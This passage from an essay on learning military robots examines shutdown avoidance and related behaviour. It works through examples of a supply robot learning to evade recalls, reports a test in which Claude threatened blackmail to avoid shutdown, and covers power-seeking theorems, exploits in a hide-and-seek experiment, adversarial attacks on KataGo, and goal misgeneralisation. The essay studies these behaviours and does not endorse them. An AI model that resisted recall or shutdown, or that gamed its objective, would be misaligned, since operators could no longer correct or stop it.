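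One mechanism researchers study is the dormant unit. A network consists of many small units, and a common type adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is negative. If training pushes a unit so far that its sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's result, so training stops adjusting them and the unit stays dormant. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets selected units to fresh starting values during ordinary training.

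Newer remedies work well in some tests. *Forager* (2026) compares several in a small simulated world, using two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DQN. With PPO, pulling the weights back towards their starting values removed the loss completely, and two other remedies removed most of it. DQN had no severe loss to begin with. These results suggest that engineers can manage the problem in simple settings, but they do not show that a robot could keep learning through a year of combat.

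Researchers still disagree about the cause of plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) called it unknown. In April 2026, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* claimed to have identified two causal mechanisms. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, who tested their policies in simulation and on a real robot arm, wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had clearly identified the causes. Without an agreed cause, engineers cannot easily check whether a network in the field is losing plasticity until its performance suffers.

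Engineers who retrain a fleet can avoid much of this by training from scratch on all the data they have kept. A robot on its own would need enough storage and computing power to do the same.

### Computing power and energy on a small machine

Using a trained model takes much less computation than training it. *Pagoda* (2025) explains that a model in use needs only a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. It repeats these steps for every batch of examples, usually many times.

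Small machines can therefore run policies that they could not have trained. Eschmann and colleagues' policy has only 2,084 adjustable numbers and uses less than a tenth of the computing power of even their smallest drone. Training it took about 36 hours on a laptop. *REFLEX* (2026) mentions another policy, with 5,000 adjustable numbers, that runs 500 times a second on the flight controller of a tiny drone. Ren and colleagues' in-flight learning, by contrast, needed a workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card.

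Larger robots can carry enough computing power to train a model, but training takes time and energy. *Fulcrum* (2025) gives figures for ResNet, a common image-recognition model, on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots and vehicles. At full power, one pass through the training pictures took 3.1 minutes at 51.1 watts, or about 2.6 watt-hours. In a low-power setting, it drew only 14.7 watts but took 25.6 minutes, so it used more than twice as much energy, about 6.3 watt-hours.

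If retraining took 50 passes, the robot would need about two and a half hours and 130 watt-hours at full power. That is probably more energy than most small drones carry. A ground robot could retrain overnight while it charged, if somebody had labelled the pictures.

Short peaks in power demand can also be a problem. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a project to train a model on board a spacecraft. In a ground test, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds of training. An earlier stress test had used more power on average, but training caused brief surges of current that the spacecraft's power system could not supply. Switching the computer from a 20-watt to a 15-watt mode solved the problem.

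Very small chips can train very small models. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026), a chip trained a model on 90 images in about nine minutes, using 0.07 watt-hours. But *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) excludes low-power boards from its study of larger models because those boards have too little memory and power for such training to be practical.

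These limits matter most for a machine that retrains its recognition or movement software on board. The supply robot stores only two numbers for its roads and could update them on almost any chip, so a faster computer would not shorten its 353 days of runs.

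## Whether the lack of animal instincts makes weapons safer or less adaptable

Most animals start life with instincts that no machine inherits. Writers disagree about whether this lack makes autonomous weapons safer or more dangerous. It may also partly explain why a robot needs hundreds of runs to compare two roads. The word "instinct" has different meanings in these arguments. It can mean a drive to survive and dominate, the fear and inhibition that people feel in combat, or the knowledge that an animal has before it learns anything. A machine can lack one of these and still acquire something like another.

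### LeCun and Zador on the drive to survive

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They describe intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge to pursue a goal, and say that it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that stayed alive and reproduced. AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador add that intelligence and dominance do not always go together even among animals. Orangutans are among the most intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

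In their article, LeCun and Zador expected people to turn AI into weapons and thought that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war. But they believed that even those robots would "remain under our command". For a weapon, remaining under command would have to mean that its operators can call it back and that it complies.

The lack of animal instincts removes only one source of self-preserving behaviour. Training by reward might also produce a machine that keeps people from switching it off, even if it has nothing like an animal's fear of death.

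### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this objection in the exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has a small chance of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person first. The highest-scoring policy is to press the button, although nobody programmed the robot to hate people or want to live. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it matters only because it lets the robot deliver the coffee.

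LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be foolish to leave out terms that penalise dangerous behaviour, or a way to add them later. If those safeguards failed, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second machine to stop it. He also thought instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Zador doubted that attacking a person would often be the best plan, since people retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to giving 642 and −638 as two numbers that add to 4, which is correct but not a natural answer.

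Russell answered that pressing the button was still optimal in the problem he had defined. He added that companies do give powerful systems the wrong objective, citing Facebook, which had once maximised clicks. LeCun considered this normal, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. He suggested that he and Russell probably agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update them.

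LeCun's safeguards are harder to rely on with weapons. Armies want weapons that are difficult to destroy, and the enemy may jam the link an operator needs to change a weapon's objective in the field. A machine that stops rogue weapons would probably need weapons of its own. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the exchange, thought Russell was worried about this because the defensive robots could have faulty objectives too. LeCun thought of these robots as police with authority only over AI systems.

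### What it is worth to prevent a recall

The supply robot example, with simpler scoring than before, illustrates the calculation. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for a delivery and nothing if its operator recalls it by radio. The operator recalls it on one trip in ten, so a trip on the open road earns an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 points. Another track runs through a valley without radio reception, so every recall fails there. The extra distance reduces the score by 0.02 points, so a trip on this track earns 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 points.

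Training on these scores favours the valley. The policy needs no concept of being switched off, because it has learned only which route to take. That choice is a tactic, and someone reading the trip records might notice only that the robot often uses the valley.

The valley route earns 0.08 points more than the open road, so any larger penalty for entering the valley reverses the robot's choice. With a penalty of 0.10, a valley trip earns 0.88. This supports LeCun's view that a simple extra term can solve the problem, but the right size depends on the circumstances. If the engineers apply the penalty only when the robot misses an actual recall, it affects one trip in ten and must be greater than 0.8. A penalty that was large enough can also become too small as the war changes. If refugees start using the roads and the operator recalls the robot on three trips in ten, the open road earns 0.70,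 and the valley is better again even with the 0.10 penalty.

The engineers could instead award 1 point for obeying a recall, which raises the open road's score to 1.00. But if they awarded 1.2 points, a policy that could provoke recalls, perhaps by reporting false faults, would score higher by doing so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers both cases. Under certain assumptions about consistent preferences, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being off.

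Thorstad objects that this leaves out the information in a request to stop. His dog would like to eat something foul it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A recall could similarly be evidence that continuing is a bad idea. Suppose the supply robot also loses 3 points for a trip that harms civilians, and half of all recalls come when continuing would cause that harm. Continuing after a recall then scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 on average, whereas stopping scores 0. The valley also becomes the worse route, at 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.78 points, because the robot would miss useful warnings there. But this works only if the engineers include the harm in the score and the simulator shows when recalls and harm occur together.

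Armies may also have a reason to make weapons ignore some recalls, because the enemy can forge them. Suppose 60 of 100 recall messages in training are forgeries, and the policy earns a point for each forgery it ignores and each genuine recall it obeys. If it cannot tell them apart, it earns 60 points by ignoring every recall and 40 by obeying every recall, so it learns to ignore recalls from its own side too. If a separate program checked where messages came from, the policy would not need to be trained to tell genuine recalls from forged ones.

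### One-way weapons and frozen models

A one-way munition can have the same incentive to avoid a recall as a robot that returns. If it earns 1 point for the strike and nothing afterwards, surviving the strike adds nothing to its score, which fits LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee. But if a recall succeeds one time in ten before the strike, and preventing it deducts 0.02 points, the munition again averages 0.90 points if it allows recalls and 0.98 if it prevents them.

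If a reusable robot's policy counts points from future trips, the robot loses more when it is destroyed than a single-use one does. With twenty trips left, each worth 0.9 points, it would lose 18 points. Depending on how the engineers count those points, training could make the robot very cautious, even though its software contains no explicit instruction to survive.

A frozen model acts on such incentives only if training taught it to. The simulator must have included recalls, the policy must have had an action that prevented them, and the score must have fallen when a recall succeeded. As LeCun noted, a model trained in advance does not use its objective while it is working. An essay on the website Human Progress gives the example of a chess program that chooses moves to help it win but never resists being unplugged just before checkmate. The program has no move that affects its power supply.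 Most of the learned software in Ukrainian drones is similarly limited.

A robot with on-board learning could discover the valley, but slowly. It would need about 110 trips on the open road to establish a difference of 0.08 points by the statistical standards used earlier to compare two roads. A simulator can run that many trips almost at once. An unwanted tactic of this kind is therefore more likely to appear in a simulator than at the front, so engineers have a chance to find it by sending recalls in tests.

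Fleet retraining can favour survival in another way. Human Progress accepts that an unsupervised contest in which the surviving machines reproduce would create a strong drive to survive, but argues that people currently select AI systems much as breeders select domestic animals. Careless use of combat records could bring back some of the selection for survival. Suppose half of a hundred supply robots turn back at the first shot and half drive on. Nine in ten of the cautious robots return, but only five in ten of the others. If only the returning robots supply records, there are 45 records of turning back and 25 of driving on. A new model that imitates these records turns back 64 per cent of the time, and after another round about 76 per cent. This happens even though nobody rewarded survival and the robots that turn back deliver nothing. The engineers can correct it by also counting the lost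 robots.

### Turner's theorem and its assumptions

The coffee robot is one example, and critics can reasonably ask how typical it is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, partly in response to the dispute over whether such fears come from treating machines like people. Their agent moves through a finite number of situations, called states, and its action determines the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. They define power as how well the best policy could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

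*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of Pac-Man, who can either die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so staying alive is best for twice as many reward functions as dying is. With nine fruits, it would be best for nine times as many.

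Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. Since an agent that has been switched off has no options, avoiding shutdown is usually optimal in them.

In the theorem, "most" means most of all the possible rearrangements of the rewards, but engineers do not pick one at random. If they give a recall the same value as a delivery, they may have chosen one of the less common reward functions that do not favour staying on. The theorem shows that an objective can encourage shutdown avoidance without anyone intending it, but it does not give the probability that a particular drone will avoid a recall.

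The original theorem also concerns optimal policies for an agent that can observe its whole environment, which no drone at the front can do. Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. For example, an agent that chooses at random among Pac-Man's three outcomes still survives two times out of three. A trained agent may also pursue something other than its reward, because reward changes the weights during training but doesn't guarantee that the model will seek reward in new situations.

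More power is not always useful. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, but the first is optimal only one third of the time because it can be a detour.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that did not occur in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a new situation allows shutdown and many ways to continue, most of those functions favour continuing. Thorstad thinks this ignores how modern models generalise, since a model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one either. His point is strongest for large models with broad training, because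 a small steering policy may have learned nothing about recalls that it could apply on a new front.

### Tests in which models resisted shutdown

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which its language model Claude 4 had access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

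Human Progress interprets the model's blackmail as role-play. The essay says the scenario consistently pointed towards blackmail, with colleagues mourning the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. A language model trained on human writing will continue such a story in the expected way. The essay still concludes that people should not give these systems unrestricted access to email or bank accounts, because a threat can do harm whether or not the model has any lasting wish to survive. A weapon that ignores a recall because the situation resembles a story can also do harm without such a wish.

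Thorstad also discusses a 2026 study in which some of the most capable language models often resisted shutdown, and one still did so fairly often after clear instructions to comply. He objects that the study covered a single task, that nothing in it threatened serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of thirteen models. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down or why. Thorstad concludes that designers should make shutdown requests clear and explain them. Jamming on a battlefield may sometimes make that impossible.

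Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He says an agent may have other goals, such as respect for human wishes, that outweigh self-preservation, and that such a catastrophe would defeat many goals the agent might have. These arguments are much less reassuring about weapons, because a munition that misses a recall can kill the people in one house without interfering with any goal its designers included in its score.

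None of these tests involved a weapon. A small model that only matches camera images was not trained on stories about rebellious machines and cannot write threats. The evidence would be more relevant if an army used a large language model to choose routes or interpret orders for its drones.

One proposed remedy is to train agents not to prefer longer runs to shorter ones. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid-like worlds where agents collected coins. Thorstad objects that this training can make agents less useful. Suppose a supply robot can deliver one crate and stop, or change its battery and deliver three. If the robot chooses each option half the time, it averages two crates instead of three. An army might accept that loss in a weapon, but would probably be less willing to accept it in a supply robot during a shortage.

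### Why a robot without fear might hold fire

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin sees a robot's lack of a survival drive as an advantage for civilians. A soldier who cannot tell whether a figure is hostile may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. Arkin's later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, describes this as a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in which the robot takes on risk for the civilian.

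A crude calculation shows when the lack of a survival instinct makes a weapon safer. Suppose that killing a civilian counts as a loss of 10, and that a hostile figure will hit any soldier or robot that waits. A soldier who also counts his own death as a loss of 10 minimises the expected loss by firing when the figure is more than 50 per cent likely to be hostile. If the army counts the destruction of a robot as a loss of 1, the robot should fire only when that likelihood is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

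The robot's restraint depends on those values, and they can change during a war. If robots become scarce and the army raises their value to 5, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 15, or about 67 per cent. It falls to the same level if the army leaves the value at 1 but adds 4 points for every enemy hit, because the robot loses those points by waiting. A machine without fear can also be reckless. The simulated fighter agent, for example, attacked head-on because of how it was scored.

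Research on people supports part of Arkin's case. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), cites an experiment in which anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. In another, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering, and induced anxiety almost doubled their share of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 per cent. In a third, soldiers under stress shot at more figures, friend or foe, which the researchers attributed to a desire for self-preservation.

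Anger has similar effects. Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The true figures may be higher, because respondents were reporting their own misconduct.

Arkin's laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he did not claim that suitable robots existed. The unsolved problems he listed included how to distinguish fighters from civilians and how to let a robot adjust its ethical constraints after a violation while still guaranteeing acceptable behaviour. He wanted armies to use such machines only in narrow situations alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the machines met international standards.

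### Whether people have an inhibition against killing

Other writers worry that machines lack a restraint that people have. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that Heller quotes, refers to an "innate resistance to killing". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks it matters that a soldier can choose not to shoot even when the law allows it. Duncan Purves and colleagues argue that a machine that cannot make moral judgments cannot refuse an immoral order.

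The best-known evidence for an inhibition against killing comes from S. L. A. Marshall, who wrote about American infantry in the Second World War. Arkin repeats his figure that only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed whether Marshall collected data that could support the figure. Even if it were accurate, it would not show why the men held their fire. They might have been unwilling to kill, afraid, or unable to see anyone. Arkin mentions the loneliness of battlefields where the enemy is far away, and treats the low firing rate mainly as a difficulty in training people to fight.

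Heller counters with the Vietnam War, in which about 90 per cent of soldiers reportedly fired at the enemy. He takes this as evidence that nearly 90 per cent will kill when the law permits, but soldiers can fire without aiming to kill. If both figures were right, they would suggest that training can largely overcome any inhibition against killing. The inhibition would then give civilians some protection, but not reliably.

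Human reluctance to kill may be valuable partly because it varies between people. Suppose an officer orders ten soldiers to fire on civilians, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. One refusal might not prevent the killing, but it could delay it or produce a witness. Ten robots with the same frozen model are likely to respond alike to the same inputs. If their software reliably blocks the order, none will fire, but a single bad update can remove that protection from all of them at once.

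### Heller's objection to comparing machines with ideal soldiers

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls their anger, although tired and frightened soldiers often do none of these things. He also thinks critics exaggerate the role of compassion. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below, and compassion does not protect a civilian whom a soldier mistakes for a fighter. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

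Heller adds that mercy towards an enemy soldier can lead to deaths later. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers noticed a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten to take cover. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. He uses the case to explain why the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers who pose no immediate danger.

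To guard against immoral orders, he proposes writing basic rules into the software so that a commander cannot make a weapon attack anything it has classified as civilian. This would help prevent deliberate murder, but it would not protect a civilian whom the weapon has misclassified as a soldier. If misidentification causes most civilian deaths, accurate recognition matters more than either the robot's lack of anger or the soldier's capacity for mercy.

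Heller is optimistic about recognition partly because a Chinese system sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy. That result is a poor guide to how well a weapon would recognise soldiers in mud or smoke, or soldiers using camouflage to deceive it. Comparing the weapons with real soldiers is fair, but it also requires testing real weapons in the conditions they will meet. In a long war, armies would have to repeat those tests as the enemy's appearance changes.

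Heller also says that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them, rather than deciding to kill. This describes a weapon with fixed rules fairly well, but it is less accurate for one with on-board learning, because the people who set the original rules may never have seen the ones it now follows.

### Knowledge that animals do not have to learn

In *A Critique of Pure Learning*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2019, Zador argued that animals owe much of their ability to the brain structure they are born with, not to clever learning. A young horse walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. Evolution has in effect done much of the learning over many generations, and the individual animal only has to complete it.

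The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and identifying which of 100 billion nerve cells each one leads to takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would fill more than 400,000 gigabytes. Zador concluded that genes must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain. He thought that this limit might favour general solutions that help an animal learn quickly in new circumstances.

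If he is right, the supply robot is slow to learn partly because it starts with almost no knowledge of roads, guns or observers. Suppose engineers give it some. Records from many other roads show that an enemy observer watches one road in ten, that robots come under fire on half of their trips along a watched road, and that stray shells fall on 2 per cent of trips elsewhere. After a single shelled trip, the probability that the north road has an observer is

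(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

With the original scoring, the north road is now worth about 0.5 points and the quiet south road is worth 6. The robot should change roads after one bad trip rather than hundreds, and it can do so without updating its weights.

The enemy can exploit the same knowledge. If he fires one shell at the north road and leaves, the robot still calculates a 74 per cent chance of an observer and takes the slower road. A rule that is right for most roads lets the robot adapt quickly but also makes its reaction easier to provoke.

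### Whether pretraining can replace instinct

Pretraining, in which engineers train a model on large and varied data before giving it a particular task, resembles the role Zador assigned to evolution. Training on many simulated machines has already had a similar effect on movement, letting the drones and walking robots described earlier adjust to new or damaged bodies without relearning to fly or walk from scratch.

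Pretraining also helps with recognition. A model that already distinguishes edges, shadows and vehicles should need fewer pictures to learn a new kind of camouflage than one trained from scratch. This may be part of the reason updates can take only days, although published accounts of Ukraine's retraining do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of using small models.

The case is weaker for tactics, because neither combat records nor simulators reliably cover what an enemy will do next. A policy might learn from pretraining that enemies often watch busy roads, but not that this enemy has just moved a gun to a quiet road.

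Large language models have much broader knowledge, including written accounts of ambushes, deceptions and retreats. They might suggest a sensible change of tactics after one report, whereas a small policy would need many trips. But they learned from the writing of people, who do have survival instincts. As Human Progress acknowledges, such models can imitate human lying and manipulation even if they have no human motives.

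A model can learn how a threatened person behaves from descriptions of that behaviour, without having evolved or been rewarded for surviving. This complicates LeCun and Zador's claim that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. An army that used a large language model to choose tactics because of its broad knowledge would also have to test whether the model imitates people who disobey a recall order.

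## Experiments in which learned tactics surprised their designers

Engineers can check a learned policy for tactics they have already thought of, such as driving through a valley to avoid a recall, but checking for tactics nobody has imagined is much harder. The clearest examples of such tactics come from games, where researchers set the rules and can record every attempt.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents were trained to play hide-and-seek. Two teams of one to three agents played in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 per cent of each game while the hiders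 prepared. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at every time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Neither team earned points for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned to play hide-and-seek through self-play. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building.

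The team expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts, but not the "box surfing". Training took about five days and nearly 500 million games, according to Inverse.

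Box surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself in any direction, whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box it had grabbed moved with it. An agent could therefore move a box while standing on it. The programmers had written both rules but had not considered what they allowed in combination. Such oversights are easy to make because rules can combine in many ways. Ten rules form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a realistic simulator has far more than ten rules.

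The agents also exploited plain errors. Some removed the ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles.

In another version of the game, the seekers earned points by eating food and the hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. The researchers called this "completely surprising", although the scoring rewarded it, since trapped seekers could not eat.

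The agents' rewards did not reliably show when a new tactic had appeared. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. The researchers tracked new tactics by watching games and measuring how far boxes and ramps moved. They warned that such measures would become harder to design as simulated worlds grew.

Agents also went through fewer stages when their training was less varied. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two of the six stages appeared. Air-combat engineers have good reasons to add sensors, decoys and weather to their simulators, but each addition gives the agents more ways to find a tactic that nobody planned.

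### A Go program that lost to a weak player

Both sides kept learning in the hide-and-seek experiments, but only one side did in a second set of experiments, which used the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

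Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

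The researchers repeated the training against the corrected version of KataGo and produced a second adversary, which used a different tactic. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated the program's chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. That test slightly understates the adversary's ability, because it chose its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the ring trick and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

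### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. Later versions almost always beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a repaired version, it won nearly half of its games using a variation of the trick.

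*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was extra training on ring positions, which newer versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and a copy of KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design.

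The table gives results for the ring trick. A program generally plays better when it takes more look-ahead steps before each move, and with 4,096 steps KataGo already plays much better than the best human players.

| Go program under attack | Look-ahead steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
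| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates do not form a single trend, because the researchers trained or adapted an adversary for each repaired program and gave the programs different amounts of look-ahead. More look-ahead helped KataGo defend itself. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo took 65,536 look-ahead steps.

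Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Defense is still difficult because an attacker needs only one remaining weakness. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a new weakness, unrelated to rings, that led it to give away two stones for no good reason.

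The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learning program that attacked software for finding errors in quantum computers. After the researchers retrained the software, the old attack's success rate fell from 91 to 16 per cent. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

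It is unclear whether the current KataGo can be beaten in this way. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites it as exploitable, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the win rate of over 97 per cent, but both rely on the earlier experiments. *CheatBench* (2026) uses a recent version of KataGo as an opponent in a test of whether AI agents cheat, but this does not show whether the weakness remains.

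### The choice between a frozen and a learning weapon

These results create a dilemma for an army. If it freezes a weapon's model, its testers can study exactly what they will send to the front, but so can an enemy who captures a copy. If the model keeps changing, what the enemy and the testers know about it goes out of date.

The Go experiments suggest that an update may protect a weapon for less time than its makers hope. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of about 2,220 days of computing on one graphics processor to train the ring adversary. Adapting it to the repaired KataGo took about 1,150 more days, roughly half as many, though the result was weaker.

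Suppose an enemy needs 15 days after each update to find a new weakness in how supply robots choose roads. If the army updates the robots every 20 days, the enemy can exploit them for the last 5 days of each period. Updating every 10 days would leave him no time to do this. But if a full test takes two weeks, the army would have to replace every version before it had finished testing it.

On-board learning shortens the interval further, perhaps to a single trip. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a defence of this kind for Go, in which the program updates itself while the adversary is still looking for a weakness. On a battlefield, the enemy could also influence what the machine learns, as with the plywood decoys. Fleet retraining is a compromise, because the model changes but testers can examine each version before it is released.

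### When a policy learns the wrong goal

The hiders in the food game used an unexpected method to do what their score rewarded. A trained policy can also skilfully pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often still avoided the obstacles, but it missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

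This can happen to the supply robot even though the score is correct. Suppose the forward position has a radio beacon and stands beside a tall mast, and a delivery there earns 10 points. The robot's policy predicts a destination's score by adding one weight for the beacon and another for the mast. The beacon and mast always appear together in training, so weights of 10 and 0 predict the score perfectly, as do weights of 2 and 8, and training does not favor either pair.

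Then the soldiers move and take the beacon with them. With weights of 10 and 0, the robot follows them, but with weights of 2 and 8, it gives the mast 8 points and the soldiers 2, so it drives to the mast, perhaps dodging shellfire on the way. Nobody has changed its weights or its score. If the engineers had separated the beacon from the mast in some of the training runs, the robot would have made wrong predictions with the second pair of weights, and training would have corrected those weights.

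Variety in training helped in CoinRun too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew the coin's position was the problem, while a weapon's designers would have to guess which coincidences in their training data will not hold in the war.

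Continued learning can also correct a wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. The agent went for the coin, although it received no information about rewards in those levels. The result comes from one game and a specially designed method, but it suggests that learning in service does not always make a machine's goals less reliable.

Evidence on weapons is much thinner. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of goal misgeneralisation in which a surveillance drone that is supposed to follow enemy movements starts following aid convoys. But the drone might have mistaken the convoys for military ones. To tell the difference, testers would have to check whether it still followed the convoys after its software had labelled them correctly.

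### Whether learning can change a weapon's goals

Some people argue, and some legal writing on learning weapons assumes, that learning changes only a weapon's methods, while people fix its goals. But *Escape of the Gaak*, a 2016 University of Oxford blog post, warns that machines able to change their sub-goals may one day "begin changing the very goals themselves".

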